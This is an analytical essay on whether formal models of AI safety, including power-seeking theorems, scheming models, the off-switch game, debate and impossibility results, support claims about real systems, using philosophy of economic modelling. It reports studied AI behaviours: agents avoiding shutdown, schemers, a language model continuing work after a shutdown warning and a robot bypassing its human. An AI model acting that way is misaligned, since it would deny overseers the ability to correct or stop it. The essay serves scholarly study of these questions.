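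Halting isn't quite enough for their purpose, either. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether T halts. Limiting the length of the inputs removes this difficulty, and their neural network has such a limit. The reply therefore shows that the 2021 theorem does not rule out provably safe systems, but not that anyone can make a very capable system this way.

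The summary of a newer impossibility result includes more of its conditions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably", even across all finite hardware. This does not rule out the cautious checker, which is incomplete because it rejects some safe systems.

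### Learning from any source of examples

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI system by machine learning. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to choose humanlike behavior slightly more often than chance, which is 25 percent in a situation where two of eight possible behaviors would be humanlike. She doesn't have to succeed in building such a program every time she tries.

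The paper proves that this problem, which it calls AI-by-Learning, is NP-hard. An efficient solution would therefore give efficient solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists expect to have none.

The proof starts from a different problem. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable. Dr. Ingenia's learning method would make it easy. One could give the method the labeled strings and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second almost certainly would be. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning therefore can't exist if Hirahara's problem is intractable.

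The labels in Hirahara's problem can come from any source that a fast program could imitate. The proof therefore rules out a method that works for every such source, but Dr. Ingenia needs one that works for human behavior.

Suppose each label is the first digit of its string. Almost any method will learn this. Now suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key produces each label. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible method can find the key among about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A method that solved AI-by-Learning would have to succeed in both cases. The proof does not show that human behavior is more like the cipher case than the first-digit case.

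Guerzhoy (2024) made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* and showed that ignoring it leads to false conclusions. Every step of the proof still works if one replaces "human behavior" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks do learn to label those photographs. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

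Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia has a much easier job than real engineers, so the real problem must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy answers that their model makes the job easier in some ways but harder in another, because it requires a method that works for any source of examples. He also considers a possible defense, that the proof covers only sources a fast program can imitate. He reports that van Rooij considers this restriction important. It is a real restriction, but the cipher satisfies it too, so it doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

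Closing this gap would require a mathematical description of human behavior and a proof that learning it is hard. Finding one part of that behavior that can't be learned wouldn't be enough. For example, people sometimes encrypt messages with secret random keys, and no machine could learn to predict the results without the keys, but this has no bearing on whether a machine can think like a person. The proof would also have to account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data, as some neural networks' assumptions suit natural images.

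Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that learning humanlike behavior is tractable, so the question remains open. Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that rigorous tests will show this. Such tests are the right way to find out how closely a system resembles people, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a particular result.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses this exchange as a case where formalization helped expose a flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues had stated their problem exactly, so Guerzhoy could point to a symbol that stood for human behavior in the introduction but for any source at all in the proof.

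### What a good regulator needs

Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that observes a system's state and responds to it. The state and response together determine an outcome. They call the regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome's entropy is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. By this standard, a heating system that keeps a room at a constant 50°C is as successful as one that keeps it at 20°C.

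Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and the room stays at 20°C if the regulator heats it in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools it in hot weather. The best regulator has a different response for each kind of weather, so its responses mirror the system's states, as the title suggests.

The theorem itself is weaker. If a regulator responds to some state at random, and its responses can lead to two different outcomes, it can reduce entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the outcome that is more common overall. For example, changing the overall probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. So under a best regulator, each state leads to a single outcome. The regulator might still choose at random between two responses with the same effect, such as doing nothing and running a fan. Conant and Ashby exclude this by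 considering only the simplest of the best regulators, which always responds to a given state in the same way. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

Now suppose the room is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather if the regulator does nothing. The simplest best regulator never does anything. It still counts as a model because it has a fixed response to each kind of weather, even though the response is always the same. According to the abstract, the regulator must be "isomorphic" to the system, meaning that their states match one to one. This example shows that the theorem doesn't establish that.

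In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth quotes the abstract and calls its claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing how a system works from information about it. To repair the theorem, he changes the problem so that the regulator needs a model in something closer to that sense. The regulator first receives incomplete data about the system and stores something in a limited memory. It later learns which of many tasks it has to perform, and must then rely on what it stored.

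Suppose the data are a morning weather report and the only possible task is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The regulator may need to remember only whether rain is more likely than not. Now suppose it will instead be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price not yet announced. If the price is 65 cents, it should buy when the chance of rain is 70 percent and refuse when it is 60 percent, so its memory has to distinguish the two. If any price is possible, it has to remember the probability itself. Wentworth's theorem is that when the later tasks are varied enough, the memory must contain the probability of every state of the system, given the data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also extends the original result to cases where the state and the response don't fully determine the outcome.

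#### World models in capable agents

More recent theorems also infer that an agent has a model from its success at a variety of tasks. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that if an agent performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues considered agents that can achieve many different goals, including ones that take many steps, almost as reliably as possible. They proved that anyone who sees what such an agent chooses for different goals can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

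Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and an agent gets ten pulls. Before it starts, it must bet on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. For k = 6, a perfect agent bets on "more than six", which has a probability of 0.65. For k = 7, it bets on "at most seven", which has a probability of 0.62. Someone who knows nothing about the lever can infer from these two bets that each pull opens the door with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pulls would narrow the range.

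The theorem depends on the variety and length of the goals. An agent that cares only about the next pull has to know which of two levers is better, but not how good either one is, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings with randomness and incomplete information.

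These results come much closer than the 1970 theorem to justifying the slogan, but they still use "contain" in a special sense. Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. But their proof shows only that the agent's choices across many goals reveal the probabilities. The agent might never compute them all at once or use them to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model.

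### How the summaries go wrong

The containment and learning theorems both concern all cases, but their summaries apply them to a single case. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, a class of logic puzzles that is NP-hard as a whole. A computer can quickly solve any SAT puzzle whose clauses each have at most two terms, so showing that a particular puzzle is hard requires studying that puzzle.

Another mistake is to draw practical conclusions from a result about how a problem scales. Intractability describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, and doesn't determine how much work a problem of a given size requires. A method that takes 2 to the power of n/1,000 steps is intractable, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 10,000. When n is 100,000, it needs about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues write that situations of human-level complexity would consume astronomical resources, but their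 theorem doesn't show where on such a curve those situations lie. People can also wrongly assume that something is practical because it is possible in principle. Any real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could predict everything it will do. But as Melo and colleagues point out, a single megabit of memory has about 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states.

Readers also replace a defined word with its ordinary meaning. "Model" is the clearest example, and "containable" is another, because most people would say they had contained a machine if they kept it switched off. Many people also take "power" in Turner's theorems to mean power over others.

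The title of the good regulator theorem also presents a sufficient condition as a necessary one. A regulator can achieve the best possible regulation by responding to each state in a fixed way, but one that chooses at random between equally good responses does just as well. People misread coherence theorems in a similar way when they infer that an agent must maximize expected utility from the fact that doing so avoids dominated strategies.

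### An accurate headline

The press release could have had this headline: "No algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people."

The new headline replaces "control" with "tell" because the theorem concerns prediction, and people can control a machine without predicting everything it might do. The words "for every possible program" restore the condition that the original left out. The headline also omits superintelligence, since the program in the proof doesn't have to be intelligent. It only runs another program and then causes harm if that program stops.

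## How a simplified model can support a claim about the world

Even an accurate headline describes only a theorem. Applying the theorem to AI systems requires an argument that those systems resemble the objects in the proof closely enough. Philosophers of economics have debated a similar problem for decades, because economists regularly draw conclusions about real markets from models with false assumptions.

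### Schelling's checkerboard

A standard example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling scattered 138 counters of two types, stars and zeros, at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares. A counter's neighbors are the counters on the eight squares around it. If at least half of them are of its own type, it stays where it is. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition.

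At the start, 43 counters had too few neighbors of their own type. On average, 53 percent of a zero's neighbors were zeros and 46 percent of a star's neighbors were stars. In one run, by the time every counter had enough neighbors of its own type, the averages had risen to about 83 percent for zeros and 80 percent for stars.

The rule doesn't require this much separation. If stars and zeros alternated like the colors of a checkerboard, every counter would have about half its neighbors of its own type, and none would need to move. But when a counter moves, it can leave its old neighbors with too few of their own type. A star surrounded by four stars and four zeros stays. If one of those stars leaves, only three of the remaining seven neighbors are stars, so this star moves too.

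Schelling wanted to understand racial segregation in American cities, but he modeled only individual choice and left out organized discrimination and differences in income. He wrote that individual choice might rank third among the three as a social concern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of online research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how segregation in America began.

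In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) divides an argument like Schelling's into three claims: a pattern occurs (here, sharp segregation), a certain cause operates (a mild wish not to be heavily outnumbered), and the cause produces the pattern. The model supports only the claim that the cause can produce the pattern, and the first two claims need observation.

Arguments about advanced AI are in a weaker position, because nobody can yet observe whether the pattern they describe occurs. Researchers can see segregation on a map of a city, but they can't record how a superintelligent system responds to a shutdown command, because no such system exists.

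### What a false model can still teach

On one view, a simplified model isolates a single mechanism. *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems* (Mäki, 2009) describes models as stand-ins for real systems, with idealizations that exclude other influences. How closely a model has to resemble the real system depends partly on the modeler's purpose. For a formal model of AI to succeed in this way, its mechanism has to operate in real systems, and it should still work predictably when other influences are present.

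The coffee robot model passes the second test because adding a penalty for disobedience changes the robot's choice by a calculable amount. Turner's count of reward functions does less well because making the hub slightly unreliable can reverse which choice most of those functions favor.

*Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* objects that modelers usually write down assumptions first and look for a connection to the world later, rather than starting with a concrete situation and removing things from it. This describes most of the formal models of AI well. Turner didn't begin with a working AI system and strip away its details, so he had no list of what he had left out.

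Sugden's own view fits this way of working better. He regards a model as an imaginary world, and thinks people reason from it to the real one much as they reason from one city to another. The inference is stronger if the imaginary world is credible, meaning it could have been real. The University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes his further condition that the assumptions must fit what people know about real causes.

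By that standard, Krakovna and Kramar's model of training, in which a goal is a list of unrelated entries, is not credible enough to support its conclusion. Credibility is also harder to judge for AI than for housing, because most people have had some experience of choosing where to live, while nobody has encountered a system far more capable than people.

Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, distinguish approximations from caricatures. With an approximation, the modeler hypothesizes that the assumptions are close enough to the truth to make the conclusion close to the truth. How close they have to be depends on the case. A person who errs 20 percent of the time is close enough to the off-switch game's faultless human in the game's first numerical example, but not in Neth's hotel example.

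A caricature deliberately exaggerates a feature, even to the point of distortion. Russell's robot, which wants only coffee, is a caricature of a machine whose objective is too narrow. It is informative because making the feature milder also makes the result milder. A robot that cares a little about obedience still disobeys when enough coffee is at stake. The debate theorem is harder to defend this way, because debaters with large but limited computing power can still lose completely to an obfuscated argument.

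Gibbard and Varian also answer the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in some passages that only a model's predictions matter, not the realism of its assumptions. They reply that people use models to predict what will happen in new situations, and that past success at prediction is a reason to trust a model in a new situation only if it succeeded because its assumptions were accurate. The reply is strong for AI because nearly every claim about more advanced systems is about a new situation.

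A less demanding role for a model is to show how something could happen, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. In *Understanding with theoretical models*, Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014) use Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation to argue that a model belongs in a "menu" of possible explanations. Adding an explanation to the menu can improve understanding even if that explanation turns out to be wrong in a given case.

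For a simplified model of AI to support a claim about real systems, researchers need to list the alternative explanations and look for evidence that separates them. Suppose a language model keeps working after a shutdown warning. It may have a goal that shutdown would frustrate, as in the theorems, but it may instead be following an earlier instruction to finish the task or treating the warning as possibly fake. The tests in which clearer instructions and signed requests reduced resistance helped separate these explanations.

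Researchers can also use one model to respond to another. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, recommend judging a model as part of a family of models and by its place in an argument. Hubinger's model of scheming, for example, succeeds as a reply to the claim that any argument for scheming would also predict overfitting, though it makes little sense as a description of a neural network.

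The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers underestimate their progress because they look for truths without exceptions and overlook how their models have improved. His example is Rudolf Carnap's formal account of meaning. On this view, a formal model of AI should be better than earlier ones, even if it has exceptions. The work on debate meets this standard, since later protocols handle some arguments without the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumed.

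### Robustness analysis

Modelers often don't know which of their false assumptions are harmless. They can change an assumption and check whether the result still holds, which is called robustness analysis. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen give the example of social scientists who test whether Schelling's result depends on his rule for where people move.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend the practice by separating three kinds of assumption:

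- **Substantial assumptions** describe the mechanism that interests the modeler. They should be realistic.
- **Galilean assumptions** remove other influences, as when a physicist ignores air resistance.
- **Tractability assumptions** make the mathematics manageable. The modeler hopes that they don't affect the result.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one place. In the model, factory workers can move between two identical regions, but farm workers can't. Production is cheaper on a large scale and shipping is costly, so firms want to be near most of their customers, and workers want to be near most of the firms. Competition and the need to serve farm workers in both regions encourage firms to spread out. Manufacturing gathers in one region if economies of scale are large, firms have strong power over prices and shipping costs are low.

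Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg, to avoid modeling a transport industry. Later economists replaced this with an ordinary linear cost and changed the formula for consumers' tastes. The main result stayed the same, so it seems to depend on the true assumption that shipping is costly rather than the false one that goods melt.

The result did change when economists added a high cost of shipping farm goods. Industry then stayed spread out even where Krugman's model predicted clustering. Krugman had left this cost out, which was a Galilean assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues count the failure of his result as a discovery because it revealed another influence on where firms locate.

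#### How agreement between models can raise confidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a mechanism produces some result in the world. If it does, a simplified model has an 80 percent chance of showing the result. If it doesn't, the model still has a 30 percent chance of showing it, because of its false assumptions. When one model shows the result, the probability that the mechanism produces it in the world rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 73 percent. If a second model with unrelated false assumptions agrees, the probability rises to about 88 percent. But if the second model has the same false assumptions as the first, it was bound to agree, so the probability stays at 73 percent.

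The benefit therefore depends on the tractability assumptions being independent of one another. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that whether a result follows from given assumptions isn't a matter of chance, so they call assumptions independent when the modeler has no reason to think that if one distorts the result, another will distort it in the same way. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the independence their argument needs is not achievable.

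Agreement between models can be misleading. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite the philosopher William Wimsatt's example of several evolutionary models that all implied that selection between groups has no effect. The models agreed because they shared a hidden assumption.

#### The objection that varied models share false assumptions

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. They consider it a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them. Modelers usually replace one or two false assumptions and leave many others in place. They also tend to take the replacements from the same standard toolbox, so the models are rarely independent.

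One example is a theorem that different kinds of auction bring in the same expected revenue. The result holds under many changes to the model, but it requires each bidder's valuation to be independent of the others'. Another example is a model of how one tree species replaces another in a forest. Its author checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but not his other false assumptions.

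Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, adds a dilemma about replacing a false assumption. If the replacement is true, the modeler could have used it from the start and had no need for robustness analysis. If it is false, the result still depends on a false assumption. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) replies that false assumptions can sometimes together cover all the possibilities. For example, if a result follows both when a quantity is above some level and when it isn't, it follows whatever the quantity is.

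Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that no model can have only true assumptions. If one false detail disqualified a model, a calculation with a slightly wrong value for the strength of gravity wouldn't represent gravity at all. They agree that a single set of modeling tools doesn't provide independent evidence, and hope it will come from many researchers with different backgrounds, some of whom will try to break the result. They also accept that robustness can't replace data and is worthless if the substantial assumptions are unrealistic.

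That concession matters most for the AI models. Turner's, Gallow's and Tarsney's models all favor the hub over shutdown when outcomes are certain. The models differ in how they treat time, rewards and outcomes, so the result is probably not a quirk of MDPs. But all three treat the possible outcomes symmetrically, as if nothing were known about which ones the agent values. Thorstad disputes this assumption for trained systems, so adding more models that share it won't address his objection.

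The off-switch game is a more successful check. Wängberg and colleagues' general version does not rely on the normal distribution or the particular pattern of human error, but it still assumes that the robot's beliefs about people are sound.

In the models of Goodhart's law, the benefit of harder optimization disappears when errors are heavy-tailed instead of normally distributed, even though the choice of a normal distribution looks like a matter of convenience. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that modelers can treat such a failure as a flaw in the model or as a new hypothesis about the world. Kwa and colleagues took the second approach and looked for heavy tails in the scores of real reward models.

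### The case that such models explain nothing

In *It's Just a Feeling*, Alexandrova and Northcott reject the claim that idealized economic models explain what happens in markets. They are responding to the philosopher Julian Reiss, who pointed out that three common beliefs conflict: economic models are false, they explain things, and only true accounts explain. Alexandrova and Northcott give up the second because, they argue, explaining an event means identifying its causes, and a false model doesn't do that.

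Alexandrova and Northcott criticize Hotelling's model of why competing firms locate next to each other. If customers' travel cost in the model grows with the square of distance instead of in proportion to it, the prediction reverses. Most people who find the model illuminating would not have guessed that this detail mattered, which suggests that they understood less than they thought. Alexandrova and Northcott warn that a feeling of insight is weak evidence of an explanation, especially among people trained to see the world through a certain kind of model. The same caution applies to researchers who are used to thinking of AI systems as reward maximizers.

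Alexandrova and Northcott prefer to judge models by cases where mistakes are expensive, such as the design of auctions. Models imply that open bidding spreads information and leads to better allocations. But small additions, such as items that are worth more together than apart, can have many further effects, so careful designers test their auctions in experiments. In successful cases, Alexandrova and Northcott hold that the tested hypotheses provide the explanation and that the models inspired those hypotheses.

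The history of debate is similar, since it took trials with people to expose obfuscated arguments. Trials like these are the place to look for why a debate between real systems succeeded or failed. But Alexandrova and Northcott's argument has less force against other uses of a model, because even a false model can disprove a general claim or show which assumption to test.

### The eight cases side by side

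Some of the AI arguments have several models, so the table gives the assumption that did most to determine the verdict.

| Verbal claim | Assumption that carries the result | What happened when someone changed it | What the model now supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most goals lead an agent to seek power (Turner and colleagues) | Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, and outcomes are certain | Selective training can outweigh the count, and uncertain outcomes can reverse it | If outcomes are certain, patient agents avoid permanent shutdown for most reward functions |
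| An agent with unknown goals will probably seek power (Gallow, Tarsney) | The agent cares about where it ends up, not how it gets there | If it also cares about its own acts, it may favor having more choices without gaining more control | Such an agent tends to prefer positions from which it can reach more of what it might want |
| Training will probably produce a schemer (Hubinger) | Making a goal long-term takes less information than specifying an aligned goal | Aligned systems became more common than schemers | A network could both generalize well and scheme |
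| Capable agents will maximize expected utility (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | The agent can rank any two options | Petersen's agent avoided sure losses without a utility function | Agents that satisfy all four axioms maximize expected utility |
| A useful agent will try to control its shutdown button (Thornley) | The agent can compare long runs with short ones | Thornley's alternative agent won't pay to change the chance of shutdown, but may neglect the button | Designers have to give up at least one of the theorem's premises |
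| A robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The human answers reliably, and the robot's beliefs allow for the truth | The robot bypassed an unreliable human, and a robot with a coding error ignored her | Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer under those conditions |
| Optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough ruins the goal (several models) | The neglected part of the goal can become very bad, or the proxy's errors are of a harmful kind | With milder limits or errors, the damage was small or optimization kept helping | The damage depends on conditions that people can partly measure |
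| It is harder to lie than to refute a lie (Irving and colleagues) | Both debaters have unlimited computing power | Limited debaters met false arguments whose flaws they couldn't find | Honesty can win if an argument is short enough to check or tolerates some errors |

In each of these cases, critics changed an assumption, and the result shrank, reversed or held only under narrower conditions. None of the disputes ended with someone finding that the central theorem was false. Some of the assumptions are easier to test than others. Researchers can measure how often people wrongly veto a good proposal, but nobody knows how to measure how much information a trained network needs to represent a long-term goal.

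### Refuting a claim and supporting a prediction

Schelling's board shows that we can't infer from a city's sharp division that its residents want it, because a much weaker preference can produce the same pattern. But the board doesn't show that weak preferences divided Chicago. That would require evidence about why people moved, and a way to separate their preferences from the effects of discrimination and income.

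A claim about all agents fails if there is a single exception. Petersen's agent is an exception to the claim that every agent without a utility function is open to exploitation. The robot in the off-switch game is an exception to the claim that every rational agent has a reason to disable its switch. Because these claims cover every possible agent, the exceptions don't have to resemble machines that anyone will build, and idealizing them does little harm to the refutation.

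An exception refutes a general claim only if the claim covers it. Suppose the claim is that every capable agent *produced by training* will maximize expected utility. Petersen's theorem refutes this only if training can produce an agent like his. Cullen and colleagues trained networks that learned to vary the length of their runs in small mazes. These networks are more relevant, but they are far less capable than the agents in the claim.

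Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, discusses the simple view that one counterexample refutes a scientific theory and no number of favorable cases can verify it. He notes that few philosophers of science still accept this view in its crude form. It suffers from what he calls error-fragility, because a single mistake about a counterexample can lead people to reject a true theory. A proof reduces this risk because others can check it, but its interpretation can still be wrong. Petersen's agent is a counterexample only if choosing the album over the egg once doesn't reveal a preference for the album, a point Petersen and Wentworth argued over.

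One example is enough to show that something is possible. Hubinger's model of scheming and the nearly correct value functions from Cross and colleagues each provide one, but neither shows how often such systems will arise.

Most claims that matter for policy are about what is likely, so a single exception or a single favorable model is almost no evidence against or for them. For example, if 999 out of 1,000 trained systems behaved like expected utility maximizers, Petersen's theorem would still be true, and it would still be sensible to expect the next system to behave like one.

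Gibbard and Varian list several kinds of evidence that a model's conclusion is close to the truth. People can check the conclusion directly, check the assumptions, or see whether a more realistic model gives a similar answer. They can't check the conclusion directly when it is about systems that don't exist yet. A more realistic model helps only if people have reason to trust the assumptions it keeps. Most of the support for a prediction about such systems must therefore come from evidence about the assumptions.

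For Turner's theorems, the relevant evidence is how strongly training favors goals that are compatible with shutdown. For debate, it is whether the questions people most need answered have arguments that still hold despite a few errors. Experiments on current systems can provide some of this evidence, but applying the results to much more capable systems assumes that the relevant features won't change as the systems improve.

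## The costs of formalizing early, and the case for doing it anyway

Anyone who builds a model of advanced AI has to choose its parts before knowing which features of the real systems will matter. A bad choice can waste years of effort and draw attention away from whatever the model can't express. It can also give a weak argument false authority, or lead engineers to fix problems that exist only in the model. Turner's work on power-seeking is the best-documented example of wasted effort, because a critic objected in public and Turner later judged his own replies.

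### Turner and Ngo on optimal policies

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told Turner in a forum discussion that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He gave the example of the optimal policy for a human, which would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants and would probably include being born with vast knowledge. Knowing this would not help anyone predict what real people do. Ngo also knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the computer game StarCraft, yet he was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

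Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He said that anyone who thinks a design is unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice should therefore have a good explanation of why the two differ. He conceded that the proofs he knew of cover only algorithms that keep a separate table entry for each situation, and that nobody uses such algorithms for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of the interesting results hold for neural networks.

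Turner also defended the simplification as a first step. He argued that someone who starts with a spherical cow and then asks which differences from real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spherical cows. Ngo objected that some abstract models are useful but others leave the people who study them understanding the subject less well than before, and that Turner hadn't shown which kind his was. In Ngo's view, an optimal policy is a "cheat sheet" rather than a simplified version of skill. Someone using a table of the best move in every chess position would beat any player, but studying the table would reveal little about how players learn, plan or go wrong.

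Ngo's last objection was that power-seeking would come from the goals an agent learned in training, and the goals that networks tend to learn may be very different from the reward functions in the theorems. For instance, training might easily produce agents that follow rules and only rarely produce agents that plan toward outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important, but he remained "highly skeptical" that the idealized theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

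He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was "a serious error". In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving the theorems. He blamed the widespread belief that training a system with rewards, known as reinforcement learning, produces a system that tries to maximize reward. He explained that in the algorithms developers use, the reward roughly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. If a move earns a high reward, training makes similar moves more likely, but the network need not represent the reward or try to increase it.

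Turner still thinks the theorems show something interesting, but he now applies them to the utility function an agent might have internally, over the concepts it plans with, instead of to optimal policies for a reward function. This application matters only if training produces agents that plan this way. He also used some of the work in his later research on retargetable procedures, and his replies to Ngo already contained a definition of power for algorithms that aren't optimal.

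The serious mistake was in the interpretation step. Ngo raised it in a few paragraphs of ordinary English, while the proofs took thousands of hours, so settling the interpretation first would have saved a lot of work. This is easier to see in hindsight, since Turner's replies were reasonable and nobody could have shown at the time whether Ngo or Turner was right.

### Ideas that nobody could model

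A field that insists on models can also lose good ideas that don't fit them. Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes how this happened to the theory of why poor countries stay poor. In 1943, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 workers from the land into a new shoe factory. The factory would probably fail on its own, because it needed a large market. But it could succeed if many other industries modernized at the same time, since their workers would earn and buy more.

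The argument depends on economies of scale, which give large firms power over prices. Economists of the time could not model an economy in which any firm had such power. Krugman thinks a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's could not have been published after 1970, and recalls that when he was a student the theory seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". Two of its leading figures, Albert Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal, had rejected formal modeling on principle, and their influence faded.

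In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model of the argument. In Krugman's short version, with numbers added, an economy has 100 workers for each good it makes. With traditional methods, each worker makes one unit, which sells for 1. A modern factory needs 40 workers before it makes anything, plus 0.4 of a worker for each unit, and it has to pay a wage of 1.4. It can't charge more than 1, because traditional producers would undercut it.

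If one industry modernizes alone, it still sells 100 units. It needs 80 workers at a wage of 1.4, which costs 112, so it loses 12. If every industry modernizes together, each factory employs 100 workers and makes 150 units, and people can buy them all because their incomes are higher. Each factory then earns 150, pays 140 and makes a profit of 10. The same economy can therefore stay poor or become rich. But if the modern wage is below 1.25, a factory makes a profit even if it modernizes alone, and if the wage is above 1.5, factories lose money even if every industry modernizes.

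Krugman compares the lost decades to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also regions of men with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers raised their standards, they made the coastline accurate and removed the monsters, but they also removed the real cities and rivers that no reliable traveler had measured, which left the interior blank.

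Krugman still defends modeling. In prose, the argument about factories sounded necessarily true, but the model showed that it was true only for some wages, which gives economists a reason to go out and measure. The model also showed that the trap doesn't require shortsighted investors or cultural barriers, as many people had assumed. Krugman also thinks that people who reject models still simplify, because they rely on metaphors without noticing. Joseph Stiglitz (1992), responding to an earlier version of Krugman's argument, disputes the history. He writes that the theory "never died" and was part of the intellectual background to policy in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

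In AI safety, Turner's theorems left out training, the process Ngo considered most important, because they took the agent's goal as given. Turner gives another example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which called reinforcement learning unpromising for safety because it typically involves a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has since become one of the main ways to make language models behave well. Bostrom made his argument in words, so Krugman's point about metaphors applies here too, and Turner suspects that the everyday meaning of "reward" misled people.

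### Mathiness

Formalizing an argument early can give it false authority, which mostly harms readers. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, uses "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without connecting them tightly. One model he criticizes includes "location" as an input to each country's production, though location has no unit and nobody can observe it. In the model, a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, so Romer asks whether another 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as another 5-year-old.

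In another case, two economists calculated correctly but wrongly called two assumptions about the growth of knowledge "observationally equivalent". Under the first, growth settles at a positive rate. Under the second, growth eventually reaches the same rate, but only after new knowledge arrives, which happens extremely rarely. If the average wait is a million years, anyone who measures growth in the first century under the second assumption will almost certainly see none.

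Romer fears that mathiness could drive out good theory, as bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. Readers who have wasted time on loose papers stop checking the mathematics, and then authors gain nothing from being careful. He found a published proof that requires a ratio to be less than 1, although an equation on the same page makes it greater than 1. He considers this an honest mistake, but it suggests to him that reviewers and colleagues had stopped reading closely.

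Few policymakers can check either a proof or its interpretation, which puts them in a worse position than Romer's readers. Turner wrote his essay partly because people were lobbying in Washington for AI policies, some of which seemed to him to rest on unsound arguments. Romer does not recommend abandoning mathematics. He also criticizes economists for false claims made only in words, and says that writing out a formal argument would have exposed the error in one paper.

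### Problems that come from the model

In *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The known brute-force method considers every possible program as a hypothesis about the world and keeps those that predict what the computer observes. It doesn't examine the programs' internal structure, so it can't find the carbon atoms represented there and count the diamonds. The problem gets harder if the computer later discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles, because its goal is defined in terms of atoms. Soares therefore wanted a theory of world models with several levels.

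A commenter on the post suspected that the assumption of unlimited computing power had created this problem, because only a machine with no limits could replace everything it knows with a single particle-level model. A real system would have to keep several models and switch between them. Its designers would still need to make sure that "carbon" meant the same thing in each, but the commenter expected ordinary AI research to solve that. Soares had argued in reply to someone else that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, since a machine can leave it unused. The commenter answered that the assumption can still misdirect researchers' attention.

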